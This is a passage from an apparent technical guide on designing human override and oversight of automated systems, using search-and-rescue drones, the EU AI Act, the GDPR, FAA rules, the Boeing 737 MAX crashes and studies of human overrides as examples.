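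The calculation uses a flat map on which Schwartz placed the values according to how they correlate, with compatible values close together and opposed ones far apart. The software measures the straight-line distance between two values and divides it by the largest distance between any two values on the map, so 0 means no conflict and 1 means the maximum. On an invented map with freedom at (1, 4) and authority at (5, 1), the distance between them is √(4² + 3²) = 5. If the two most distant values are 9 units apart, the score is 5 ÷ 9, or about 0.56.

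In Pfister and colleagues' example, a system tracks factory workers by GPS while they are in dangerous areas. A worker chooses freedom because he doesn't want the system to identify him. A manager chooses authority because she wants to find out who was accountable after an accident. Their score is 0.55, in the highest quarter of possible scores. The manager and the product owner, who cares about keeping workers healthy, score only about 0.27.

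Pfister and colleagues call the score a naïve baseline for deciding what to discuss first. They didn't have Schwartz's underlying data, so the distances are imprecise. They also warn that a requirement with a high score may still be acceptable, and that people may still disagree about one with a low score.

Another limit is that the score depends only on the values people pick, not on the content of the requirement. If the factory promised to delete all location data after an hour, the worker might be content, but the score would still be 0.55 unless he or the manager picked a different value. Two people who pick the same value also always score 0, even if they are pilots who both chose authority and want to command the same drone.

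"Sense of control" isn't on Schwartz's list, so a pilot who wants it has to choose a related value. Her score with a manager who picked authority is 0.55 if she picks freedom and 0 if she picks authority, although she wants the same thing from the drone either way. A team that uses the score should therefore read the written reasons as well as the numbers. Most of the 17 people whom Pfister and colleagues surveyed expected the tool to be useful, but nobody has yet tested whether it finds the conflicts that arise in real projects.

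### Model requirements

A fixed sentence pattern makes it harder to leave something out of a requirement. Pfister and colleagues base theirs on EARS, a widely known template that puts the condition first, followed by what the system "shall" do. A good pattern for operator control is: *when* something happens, or *while* something is the case, the named part of the system *shall* do one thing within a stated limit. The limit needs its own place in the sentence. Pfister and colleagues' stricter language could not express durations such as "during the night", so they had to reword some requirements.

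The five requirements below follow the pattern. The numbers are invented, and a team should replace them with figures from its own trials.

- **C1.** While the radio link is working, when the operator presses "halt", the drone shall stop and hover within 2 seconds.
- **C2.** When a drone fails to confirm a command, the console shall warn the operator within 3 seconds of the command.
- **C3.** When the operator rejects a sighting, the system shall withdraw it from every connected drone and from the rescue crew's map within 5 seconds.
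- **C4.** When a drone changes its task by itself, the console shall show the new task and the reason for it within 1 second.
- **C5.** While the drones are searching, the console shall interrupt the operator with at most 5 questions in any 10 minutes.

C5 could hide an important sighting, so it needs a companion requirement that keeps every unrequested sighting visible in a list. The team would find this risk in the scoring step, when it compared C5 with safety.

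Each requirement also needs its trace. Marczak-Czajka and colleagues draw one for the sense of control, linking the value to requirements, design decisions and the reasons behind them. A table can do the same job:

| Requirement | Why it exists | Part of the design | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Pilots want to be able to take over | Halt-and-hover command | Press "halt" at full search speed and time the stop |
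| C2 | An operator who knows that a command failed can try something else | Confirmation message | Cut the link, send a command and time the warning |
| C3 | A false sighting can send people to a log | Withdrawal message | Reject a planted sighting and look for remaining copies |
| C4 | Soldiers felt less in control of robots they couldn't see | Explanations on the console | Trigger a change of task and time the display |
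| C5 | Soldiers wanted control without extra workload | Queue for questions | Show the drones 40 shapes in an hour and count the interruptions |

The trace is useful when somebody wants to change the design. A programmer who plans to drop the confirmation messages to save bandwidth can look up C2 and see that the operator would no longer know when a command had failed.

All five requirements concern what the operator can do or know. A team can also set a target for how much control she feels she has, such as an average rating of at least 5 out of 7 after a simulated search. It should keep that target separate from the requirements, so that it doesn't accept a halt command that takes ten seconds just because the ratings are good.

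Here, for contrast, is a requirement that looks reasonable and is nearly useless:

> The system should be user-friendly and give the operator an adequate sense of control over false detections.

"Should" lets a developer treat it as optional. Nobody can measure "user-friendly" or "adequate", and the sentence asks for two things at once. It also doesn't say whether the operator needs to stop the drone, change the label or send the drone back to work, so a reassuring message on the screen might satisfy it. If the team asks the pilots what they want after a false detection and they answer that the drone should get on with the search, the requirement becomes:

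> Within 3 seconds of the operator rejecting a sighting, the drone that reported it shall start back towards the point where it left its search line.

To test this, the team can put a log in the snow, wait for the drone to report it, reject the sighting and time the turn.

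## What the law requires of human override

The rescue team could set its own time limits for halting a drone and withdrawing a false sighting. But some laws determine whether a person must be able to overrule the machine, as the EU's AI Act does for systems it classes as high-risk. Data-protection law restricts decisions about people made by software alone. In the United States, aviation rules specify what a drone's pilot must be able to do. These laws cover what people can do and sometimes what they know, but none requires that an operator feel in control.

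### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

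Article 14 then lists what the overseer must be able to do:

| The overseer must be able to | On the snowy hillside |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that the software confuses dark shapes in snow with people |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that she may start accepting sightings without looking |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what the score beside "possible victim" does and doesn't mean |
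| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She rejects the sighting of the log |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She makes the drone hover, which is safer than cutting its motors |

The top three rows are about competence and the bottom two about power. Article 26 separately requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

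Article 14 says the system must enable the overseer to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate", but it sets no time limits, so a drone that takes ten seconds to halt doesn't obviously break the law. It also lets the overseer reverse an output, but doesn't mention what followed from that output. A provider could argue that deleting the label "possible victim" is enough, even if the log's coordinates stay on the rescue crew's map. That would hardly fit the article's purpose of reducing risks to safety, but a team that wants the crew to turn round when a label is reversed should write that into its own requirements.

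For most systems, Article 14 requires only that people *can* intervene. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But this rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. That could exempt many of the organisations most likely to use the technology.

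### When the duties start, and whether they cover a drone

As of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates depend on why a system counts as high-risk:

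- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, where the AI is a safety component or is itself the product.

If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, such as a public fire service, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private rescue company could therefore still buy drones without an Article 14 stop function in the 2030s.

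A rescue drone may also fall under two sets of rules. Annex III includes AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, so software that decides where a crew goes first might be high-risk. Aviation law covers the AI that keeps the drone safely in the air, and Article 14 doesn't apply there directly. The Commission only has to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes certain aviation rules. For machinery, which could include a rescue robot on the ground, it must go further and add safety requirements that reflect those in the Act, and these must apply by August 2028. A drone manufacturer could therefore have to follow Article 14 when designing how an operator rejects a sighting, and aviation rules when designing how the operator halts the flight.

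### Decisions about people

When bank software marks a payment as fraud, the customer may want to overrule it, as well as the operator. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, people generally keep the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision, although a law that authorises such decisions can set its own safeguards.

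The UK has loosened this rule. Articles 22A to 22D of its version of the GDPR, in force since February 2026, allow most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards. It has to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. The EU's default resembles human-in-the-loop, since a person has to take part before the decision takes effect. In the UK, the machine can decide first, and a person might not review the case unless somebody complains.

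Under the UK rules, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement. The EU's data-protection authorities use a similar test in their guidelines on Article 22. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A clerk who has to confirm whatever the software proposes would not meet this test, because the clerk has no authority to change the decision.

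In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions about its drivers. Uber's software had tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings. PPC Land reported that between 2018 and 2022 the software automatically deactivated accounts it flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings. Drivers could not earn money on the platform while they were blocked. The Dutch authority found a complete absence of human intervention, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). CNIL, the French data-protection authority, had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber is appealing, and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

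The fine shows that leaving people out can be expensive, but not how much involvement is enough, because the authority found none at all. A company whose staff glance at each case for five seconds can't tell from this decision whether it complies with the law. In *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, Bas Hennis (2026), who writes for a firm that sells AI compliance training, proposes that reviewers should see why the software flagged a particular person and have the time, training and standing to disagree with it. He also points out that the duty stays with the organisation that makes the decision, even if it bought the software from somebody else.

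Hennis also wants reviewers to depart from the software's proposal often enough to prove that they can. That is a poor test if the software is good, since a careful reviewer might agree with it 500 times in a row. It could also encourage her to reject a few correct decisions just to show that she can. A better test would be to plant some wrong decisions and see whether she catches them.

### Why a person's presence isn't enough

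The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took up the same problem in September 2026. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for an AI bill and a new regulator, partly because people often don't know that AI is affecting their rights. On automated decisions, the committee concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop doesn't amount to meaningful involvement. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) summarises the committee's reasoning that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output.

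The committee's standard is advice to the government, not law. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline for a reply passed without any commitments. The standard is also demanding in practice. A drone operator usually sees the label "possible victim" before she has studied the picture, so the label may influence what she sees. Showing her the picture first would make her view more independent but take a few seconds longer.

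Tom Crick, chief scientific adviser at the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, argues in a personal capacity that a reviewer needs permission to act on her judgement and the practical power to do so in the time available. An override gives little assurance, he says, if operators don't understand it or can't use it in time, or if their organisation discourages its use. He proposes three tests of human involvement: controllability, authority and contestability. Unless a system passes all three, the human in the loop may only hide the fact that the organisation has handed the decision to the machine.

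A bank could turn these into questions about its fraud filter. Can the reviewer release a payment before the customer misses the rent? Do the bank's rules let her do it without a manager's approval? Can the customer find out about the block and challenge it? Engineers can easily forget the last question because the reviewer's console wouldn't show whether the customer can do either. Crick treats notice, reasons, challenge and redress as parts of the same system as the stop button.

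### Drone pilots in the United States

Part 107 of the US federal aviation regulations, which covers most commercial drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms), makes one certified person, the "remote pilot in command", directly responsible for the flight and gives that person final authority over it. Certification requires passing a knowledge test. During the flight, the pilot must be able to direct the drone so that it complies with the rules, and must make sure that it won't create an undue hazard if the pilot loses control of it for any reason.

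Under Part 107, a drone may fly a search pattern by itself if the pilot can still redirect it, with or without a joystick. In an emergency that calls for immediate action, the pilot may break the other rules as far as the emergency requires. Otherwise, she needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to break them. Logging an exception, as in DroneResponse's design for bad weather, doesn't replace a waiver.

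Part 107 also requires the pilot or a visual observer to be able to see the drone without binoculars throughout the flight, which rules out much of a large search unless the team has a waiver. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a separate Part 108 for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. Under the proposal, automation would do most of the flying, and a "flight coordinator" would oversee the aircraft and step in when necessary. This would shift the operator's role from steering toward supervising. The final wording may differ, so a manufacturer should check it before deciding which manual controls to leave out.

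### Should the law require a feeling of control?

Lawmakers have good reasons to leave operators' sense of control out of the law. Article 14 exists to protect people from harm, and an operator's sense of control doesn't help the missing walker if the halt command fails. If the law required manufacturers to make operators feel in control, they could comply with a reassuring display, much as dummy settings pleased social media users. An inspector can also time a halt command, whereas operators' ratings of their own control vary between people and can mislead, as they did in George and colleagues' driving experiment.

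The main counterargument is that people don't use a power they don't believe they have, so a halt command can pass every inspection and still go unused. An operator may also hesitate if she expects trouble for using it, for instance because an override delays the job and her manager counts the delays.

In a 2022 review of 41 oversight policies, described by Crick, Ben Green argues that these policies often expect people to do things they can't do reliably, and may give false reassurance about flawed systems. Other research finds that nominal reviewers approve decisions too readily. If so, a legal duty to make operators *feel* in control could make matters worse by falsely reassuring operators as well as the public.

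The objection about unused powers is serious, but operators need accurate beliefs about their control rather than stronger feelings of it. An operator should believe that the halt command works when it does and know at once when it doesn't. Article 14 already comes close to this by requiring that she be able to understand the system's limits and monitor it for faults. Regulators could make this explicit by requiring every high-risk machine to warn its operator when a command fails, as the rescue team's requirement C2 does for the drone. An inspector could then test this by cutting the radio link, having the operator press "halt", and asking her what she thinks the drone is doing.

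## Designing the override

Article 14 of the AI Act will require that people can override a high-risk system, but it leaves the form and speed of the override to the designer. These details determine whether an operator can use it. For example, if a drone is seven seconds from a no-fly zone and the operator needs nine seconds to notice the problem, press the button and bring the drone to a stop, a working halt command won't keep the drone out of the zone.

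### Forms of override

An operator can override a drone before it acts, while it acts, or for the rest of the mission.

| Form | What the operator does | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Forbids an action before it starts | The action can wait and is hard to undo | She refuses to let the drone drop a float onto overhanging branches |
| Stop | Halts the drone | There is danger and no time to find a better plan | She makes it hover |
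| Amend | Changes part of the plan | She knows something specific that the drone doesn't | She sends it to search the tree roots on the outer bank first |
| Take over by hand | Steers the drone herself | The automation has failed, and she is ready to fly | She lands it after its return command fails |
| Switch off a mode | Withdraws permission for a kind of action | The drone keeps making the same mistake | She forbids it to track shapes by itself in mist |

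Vetoes lose their value if the operator has to consider too many of them. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation's argument at international talks on autonomous weapons that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgement. The team should save vetoes for a few actions that it can't undo.

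The operator should always be able to stop a drone, because stopping requires the least understanding of the situation. Flying by hand requires the most, since she has to know where the drone is, which way it is facing and how the wind is blowing. She can also fly only one drone at a time this way.

Switching off a mode can have side effects, as one of Agrawal and colleagues' scenarios shows. Drones normally fly home when their batteries run low, but an operator may forbid this while a drone is tracking a victim. In a man-overboard search for the Navy, a drone would switch off the return by itself if it had found someone and no other drone or rescuer was nearby. It would then land in the water and serve as a beacon. The operator might have good reasons to switch the return back on, so she needs to be able to override the drone's decision to stay as well as its decision to leave.

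### What happens before and after the button press

The team has to decide who has priority when the operator and the drone disagree. In *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) advise that automation should always remain subordinate to the operator, but also that designers should consider giving it the final say in some time-critical decisions. A team can follow both pieces of advice by setting the priority separately for each function. For example, the operator's halt command could take priority over the search plan, while obstacle avoidance takes priority over her joystick. If several people can command the drone, a sensible rule is that any of them may stop it but only one named person may restart it.

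The next choice is the safe state, which is what the drone does once the operator has stopped it. Hovering suits most small drones for a minute or two, but it is less suitable when the battery is nearly empty or a rescue helicopter is approaching, and a fixed-wing drone can't hover at all. The team therefore needs a second safe state for when the first is no longer safe, such as flying home once the battery has just enough charge left for the trip.

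Before the operator can choose an override, she needs to see which drone is in trouble, what it is about to do and how long she has to act. The display should show a picture from the drone's camera next, and flight settings can stay hidden until she asks for them.

When handing control back to the system, a designer may mistake the end of an operator's command for permission to resume. In George's experiment, the car resumed soon after the driver relaxed. That may be convenient on the road, but a drone that has just been heading for a power line shouldn't resume because its operator let go of the joystick. It should wait for an explicit "resume" command, and the console should first show her where the drone will go. When the drone hands control to her, it should likewise stay in its safe state until she confirms that she has taken over.

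The system should log when the alert appeared, when the operator pressed the button, when the drone received the command and when it stopped. It should also keep a copy of what was on her screen. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether she made a bad decision or a reasonable one based on bad information.

### A time budget

Suppose a drone is flying at 8 metres per second towards the edge of a no-fly zone 60 metres away. It will get there in 60 ÷ 8 = 7.5 seconds. If the system detects the problem now, the override takes this long:

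| Step | Time | Running total | Distance at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert reaches the screen | 1 s | 1 s | 8 m |
| The operator notices it | 2 s | 3 s | 24 m |
| She understands it | 3 s | 6 s | 48 m |
| She presses "halt" | 0.5 s | 6.5 s | 52 m |
| The command reaches the drone | 0.5 s | 7 s | 56 m |
| The drone comes to a hold | 2 s | 9 s | 72 m |

The operator needs 9 seconds to stop the drone but has only 7.5, so the override can't stop it in time. Even if the drone met the team's requirement C1 by stopping within 2 seconds of the button press, she would still need 8.5 seconds.

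The table slightly overstates the distance because the drone slows down as it brakes. If it brakes evenly, it covers 8 metres in the last two seconds instead of 16 and stops after 64 metres, which is still 4 metres inside the zone.

One fix is to warn her earlier. The warning distance is the speed multiplied by the total time, so the system must detect the problem at least 8 m/s × 9 s = 72 metres from the boundary. If she takes six seconds to understand the alert instead of three, she needs 96 metres. The team should base the distance on slow responses, because a distance based on typical ones would be too short about half the time. But earlier warnings produce more false alarms, since many drones would have turned round at the end of their search line anyway.

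The other repair is to make the drone hold its position until she answers. If it hasn't received her answer by 16 metres from the boundary, it brakes by itself. A slow answer then uses up search time and battery charge but doesn't put the drone in the zone. In effect, the drone switches from human-on-the-loop to human-in-the-loop near the boundary. Firlej and Taeihagh describe a similar default in US policy on autonomous weapons, under which a weapon that can't complete an engagement as its operator intended should request more input or break off.

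The two repairs work well together because a warning at 72 metres lets an operator who responds quickly keep the search moving, while the automatic hold protects one who responds slowly.

With several drones, early warnings soon become impractical. The operator takes 5.5 seconds of the budget to notice an alert, understand it and press the button. If *n* drones raise alerts at once and she handles them one by one, the last drone needs 9 + 5.5 × (*n* − 1) seconds. That is 14.5 seconds for two drones and 25.5 for four, so the system would have to warn her 116 or 204 metres ahead. An automatic hold still needs only 16 metres, because all the drones can brake at the same time. A "hold all" button would also help, although she would then have to restart the drones one at a time.

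### What explanations add

Understanding the alert takes up a third of the budget, and a shorter explanation may serve the operator better. The DroneResponse team's *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* tested this in 2021 with 78 online workers and seven people who had experience with drones. Participants watched 90-second recordings of missions in which drones changed their behaviour and explained why, sometimes wrongly. The researchers froze the video after an explanation and asked participants what was going on.

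In two of the clips, one drone reported mist while another reported a person. When the screen showed only a brief event and action next to each drone, such as mist and "flying lower and slower", 64 percent of the online workers understood both events. With a detailed explanation box, 48 percent did. Each worker saw only one of five clips, so the groups averaged about 16 people and a few workers may account for the gap. But the workers' comments support the result. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast, and only about 20 percent reported watching the video from both drones when two raised alerts together. The time budget for several drones may therefore be optimistic, because it assumes that the operator attends to every alert.

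Explanations did little to help people notice mistakes. In a clip where a drone tracked an object that it had wrongly labelled as a person, five of the seven experts believed that a person was there. The online workers answered 23 percent of questions about this mission correctly, compared with 62.5 percent for a mission in which the drone was right. The researchers concluded that explanations had worsened automation bias, but their data don't establish this, because every clip included an explanation. The clips also showed different events, which may have affected the scores. A safer conclusion is that these explanations didn't protect people from a confident mistake.

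One of the team's design ideas could make such mistakes harder to catch. To save space, the screen showed a detailed explanation, with the relevant video frames, only when the drone's confidence was low. If the drone is wrong about a log but its confidence is high, the operator will not see the frames that might reveal the mistake. It would be better to cut the text but always show the frames.

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes mathematically which facts an algorithm should point out to a person who may also know things the algorithm doesn't. The paper measures the person's error as the expected squared difference between her estimate and the truth. Extra knowledge can never increase this error for someone who reasons perfectly, because she could always ignore it. The worst case for the designer is therefore a person with no knowledge of her own.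 If the designer chooses the highlights that minimize that person's error, nobody who knows more will have a larger error, and no other choice guarantees a lower maximum error.

This is convenient for a drone team, which can't detect what the operator has just heard over the radio but can select the explanation as if she had heard nothing. However, the proof assumes a perfect reasoner with time to think, and people in the swarm study apparently understood less when they had more to read.

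### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, the automation repeatedly counteracted the pilots. The aircraft's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

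When MCAS pushed the nose down, pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But the US accident investigator, the NTSB, explained in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) that this override was temporary. If the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down for ten seconds, the crew raised it again, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it back down. The crew then extended the wing flaps, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, it acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it every time, though not fully at the end, and the aircraft crashed into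 the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Their override worked, but each use allowed MCAS to start again.

The aircraft did have a lasting override. The day before, another crew had flown it with the same fault, and their captain flipped two cutout switches that disconnected the stabilizer's motor. When he flipped them back, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected the motor again, and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand until they landed.

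On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also appear to have used the cutout switches, but their aircraft was already badly out of trim. The switches disconnected both MCAS and the pilots' electric trim controls, leaving only a hand wheel. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the force of the air made the wheel hard to turn, so the crew switched the electric trim back on to raise the nose. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. An override may come too late if it stops the automation but also removes the quickest way to undo what the automation has done.

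Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabilizer movement and respond immediately. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement, but not the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the captain's control column also shook, and warnings showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response. Boeing had tested, in much easier conditions than the real ones, how long pilots needed to understand the problem.

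Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator, which was a warning sign (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020). Most airline pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the aircraft's certification had complied with the rules. In its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules needed to be changed.

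The FAA (2020) approved a redesign before it let the aircraft fly again. MCAS now compares both sensors and acts only once each time they detect a high nose. It also stops before the stabilizer moves too far for the pilots to control the aircraft with the column. The FAA further required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The drone that holds at the boundary follows the same principle.

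### Limits that the operator cannot override

Airliners fly every day with limits that their pilots can't exceed, although the 737 MAX may seem to show that a pilot should always be able to overrule the machine. On Airbus models since the A320, the flight computers normally prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft or rolling it past 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing's 777 makes the controls heavier near its limits, but a pilot can still exceed them by applying more force.

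The argument for a firm limit is that people make mistakes under stress, computers react faster, and airliner pilots have almost no good reason to stall. A limit can also give pilots more usable control, because they can pull back hard to avoid a mountain without worrying about pulling too hard.

But designers can't foresee every emergency. McDermott and colleagues include a requirement that automation must not prevent operators from exceeding normal limits when they judge it necessary. Limits also depend on accurate sensors. Unlike MCAS, a limit refuses commands instead of issuing its own, but a false reading could still make it stop a pilot from saving the aircraft. Airbus computers therefore drop some of their limits when the sensors disagree, so pilots lose this protection just when they are most confused. This happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009, after blocked probes had corrupted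 the speed readings. The crew couldn't quickly work out the cause from the series of failure messages, and the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic.

I think a team should limit the override when the machine can measure the danger reliably, it has to act faster than a person can, and there is almost never a good reason to do what it prevents. Flying into a tree meets all three conditions. Entering a no-fly zone doesn't, because a rescue may justify it once the team has permission. A softer limit, such as a second confirmation or a supervisor's approval, would suit that case.

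### Do overrides improve decisions?

A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a soft limit of this kind. Its staff decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse the county should investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each case's risk from 1 to 20. The tool marked the most serious cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop one.

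The county later discovered that a technical fault had made the tool show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Staff investigated 66 percent of all cases the tool had marked as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it had marked by mistake. They were better still at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15 percent of the others.

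Staff could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed, so new recruits might do worse. The study was retrospective and can't show which of these advantages mattered most. Staff still investigated more than half of the cases that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, although some may have warranted investigation for other reasons. The comparison was possible only because the county had kept the scores that staff saw, which couldn't have been reconstructed afterwards.

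*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) tested a decision tool that merchants at a car-parts retailer could overrule. Their overrides significantly reduced profits overall. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones, probably because a new product has little sales history for the tool to learn from, so a merchant's knowledge of the market is more useful.

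Newer research also finds large differences between people. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges often override algorithms, and that in one trial they followed a pre-trial risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. A 2025 study in the review found that some of its 62 judges outperformed the algorithm. Information the algorithm lacked helped predict these judges' decisions but not the others', which suggests that these judges were better at picking out what mattered. Extra information can also bring in prejudice. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also covered in the review, found that a defendant's race, age, employment and marital status predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice.

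Results from outside the courts are just as mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research on college advisers in which about two thirds of their interventions plausibly drew on context that the algorithm didn't have. It also cites an experiment in which people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate, which is when an override is most needed.

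Average results may understate the value of the override, though, because they can miss rare disasters. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) describes pricing software that listed a textbook at $23 million, and other software that priced thousands of products at a penny and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. An operator whose overrides usually make prices slightly worse could still be worth having if she catches one such error.

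How often an operator must be right when she overrides the system depends on the benefit of a correct override and the harm of a mistaken one. Let *q* be the share of her overrides that correct a real mistake, *B* the benefit of each correct override and *H* the harm of each mistaken one. Her overrides do more good than harm when *q* × *B* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *H*, which means that *q* must be greater than *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

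Suppose a needless halt wastes half a minute of searching, while a justified one prevents a crash that would lose an hour. The threshold is 0.5 ÷ 60.5, so halting is worthwhile if more than about 0.8 percent of halts are justified. Dismissing a possible victim saves five minutes of tracking a log if the operator is right, but abandons a person if she is wrong, which the team might count as a loss of 500 minutes for this calculation. The threshold is then 500 ÷ 505, so she has to be right about 99 percent of the time. The halt should therefore take a single press, while the console should make her look at the video before she dismisses a sighting.

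She can meet the higher standard only if she has information that the drone lacks. She may recognise the log from an earlier search, or the crew on the hillside may have just walked past it. The hotline staff had such information, and the merchants probably had it for new products but not for old ones. If she has only the drone's confidence score, she has no basis for overruling the drone, and the team should give her a better view of the hillside before adding a "dismiss" button.

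## Designing the reversal of an automated classification

When an operator halts the drone above the log, the label "possible victim" stays in the system and can still misdirect the other drones and the rescue crew. The false sensor reading on the 737 MAX similarly persisted through every correction the pilots made. The operator has to correct the label and also deal with its consequences, which the AI Act doesn't clearly cover.

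### The steps of a reversal

For the log, a reversal could go as follows:

1. Show the operator the video frames behind the label, the place on the map and what the drones have already done about it.
2. Let her confirm the sighting, reject it or ask for more. If the shape is partly hidden, she can request pictures from other heights and angles, as Agrawal and colleagues suggest. Until she answers, every screen should show the sighting as unconfirmed.
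3. Change the label to "not a person" instead of deleting it, and send her answer to all the drones. A deleted label would leave the next drone with no warning about the log.
4. Find every action that used the label. The system can do this only if it recorded, for each action, which sighting triggered it. If two drones reported the log separately, it has to find the actions that followed from both reports.
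5. Undo each of these actions, or compensate for it where undoing is impossible.
6. Log who rejected the sighting, when, on what evidence, and which of the corrections failed.
7. Stop the system from restoring the label at once.

Steps 4 and 5 take the most work, because one label can have many effects.

| What followed from the label | Correction | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The drone left its search line | It flies back to the point where it left | Lost time and battery charge |
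| Three other drones stored the sighting | The system withdraws it and waits for each drone to confirm | A drone out of radio range still has it |
| The crew set off | The operator calls them back | They have already climbed a dangerous slope |
| A second drone dropped its only blanket | Another drone stands by with a blanket | The first blanket is lying beside the log |
| The police told the walker's family | The police call again | The family has had false hope |

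If the software keeps no record of the rejected sighting, it will probably flag the log again on the next pass. If it suppresses every detection within 50 metres, it may miss the walker lying nearby. A safer rule would list new detections at the same spot without interrupting the operator, and alert her again if the shape moves, gives off heat or looks clearly different. The rule also has to allow for errors in the drone's position, which Agrawal and colleagues expect to be larger in places such as canyons.

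They also suggest using operators' answers to retrain the vision model. That could reduce false sightings on later missions, but somebody should check the answers first, since an operator who mistakes a person for a log would teach the model to do the same.

### Actions that cannot be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a situation exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever restores it must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. These conditions were written for software, but they also apply to the hillside search. A search plan on the console can meet all three. The call to the family fails the third, because the police can correct what they said but the family has already heard it.

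An irreversible action needs a waiting period in which the operator can still reject the label with little consequence. The wait doesn't have to delay the rescue. Suppose the second drone takes 90 seconds to carry its blanket to the walker labelled as a victim. It can set off at once, because it can turn round, and it needs the operator's answer only before it releases the blanket. If she answers within 90 seconds, the walker loses no time. The team should look for a similar split in every irreversible task, so that the drones can start the reversible part immediately and delay only the rest.

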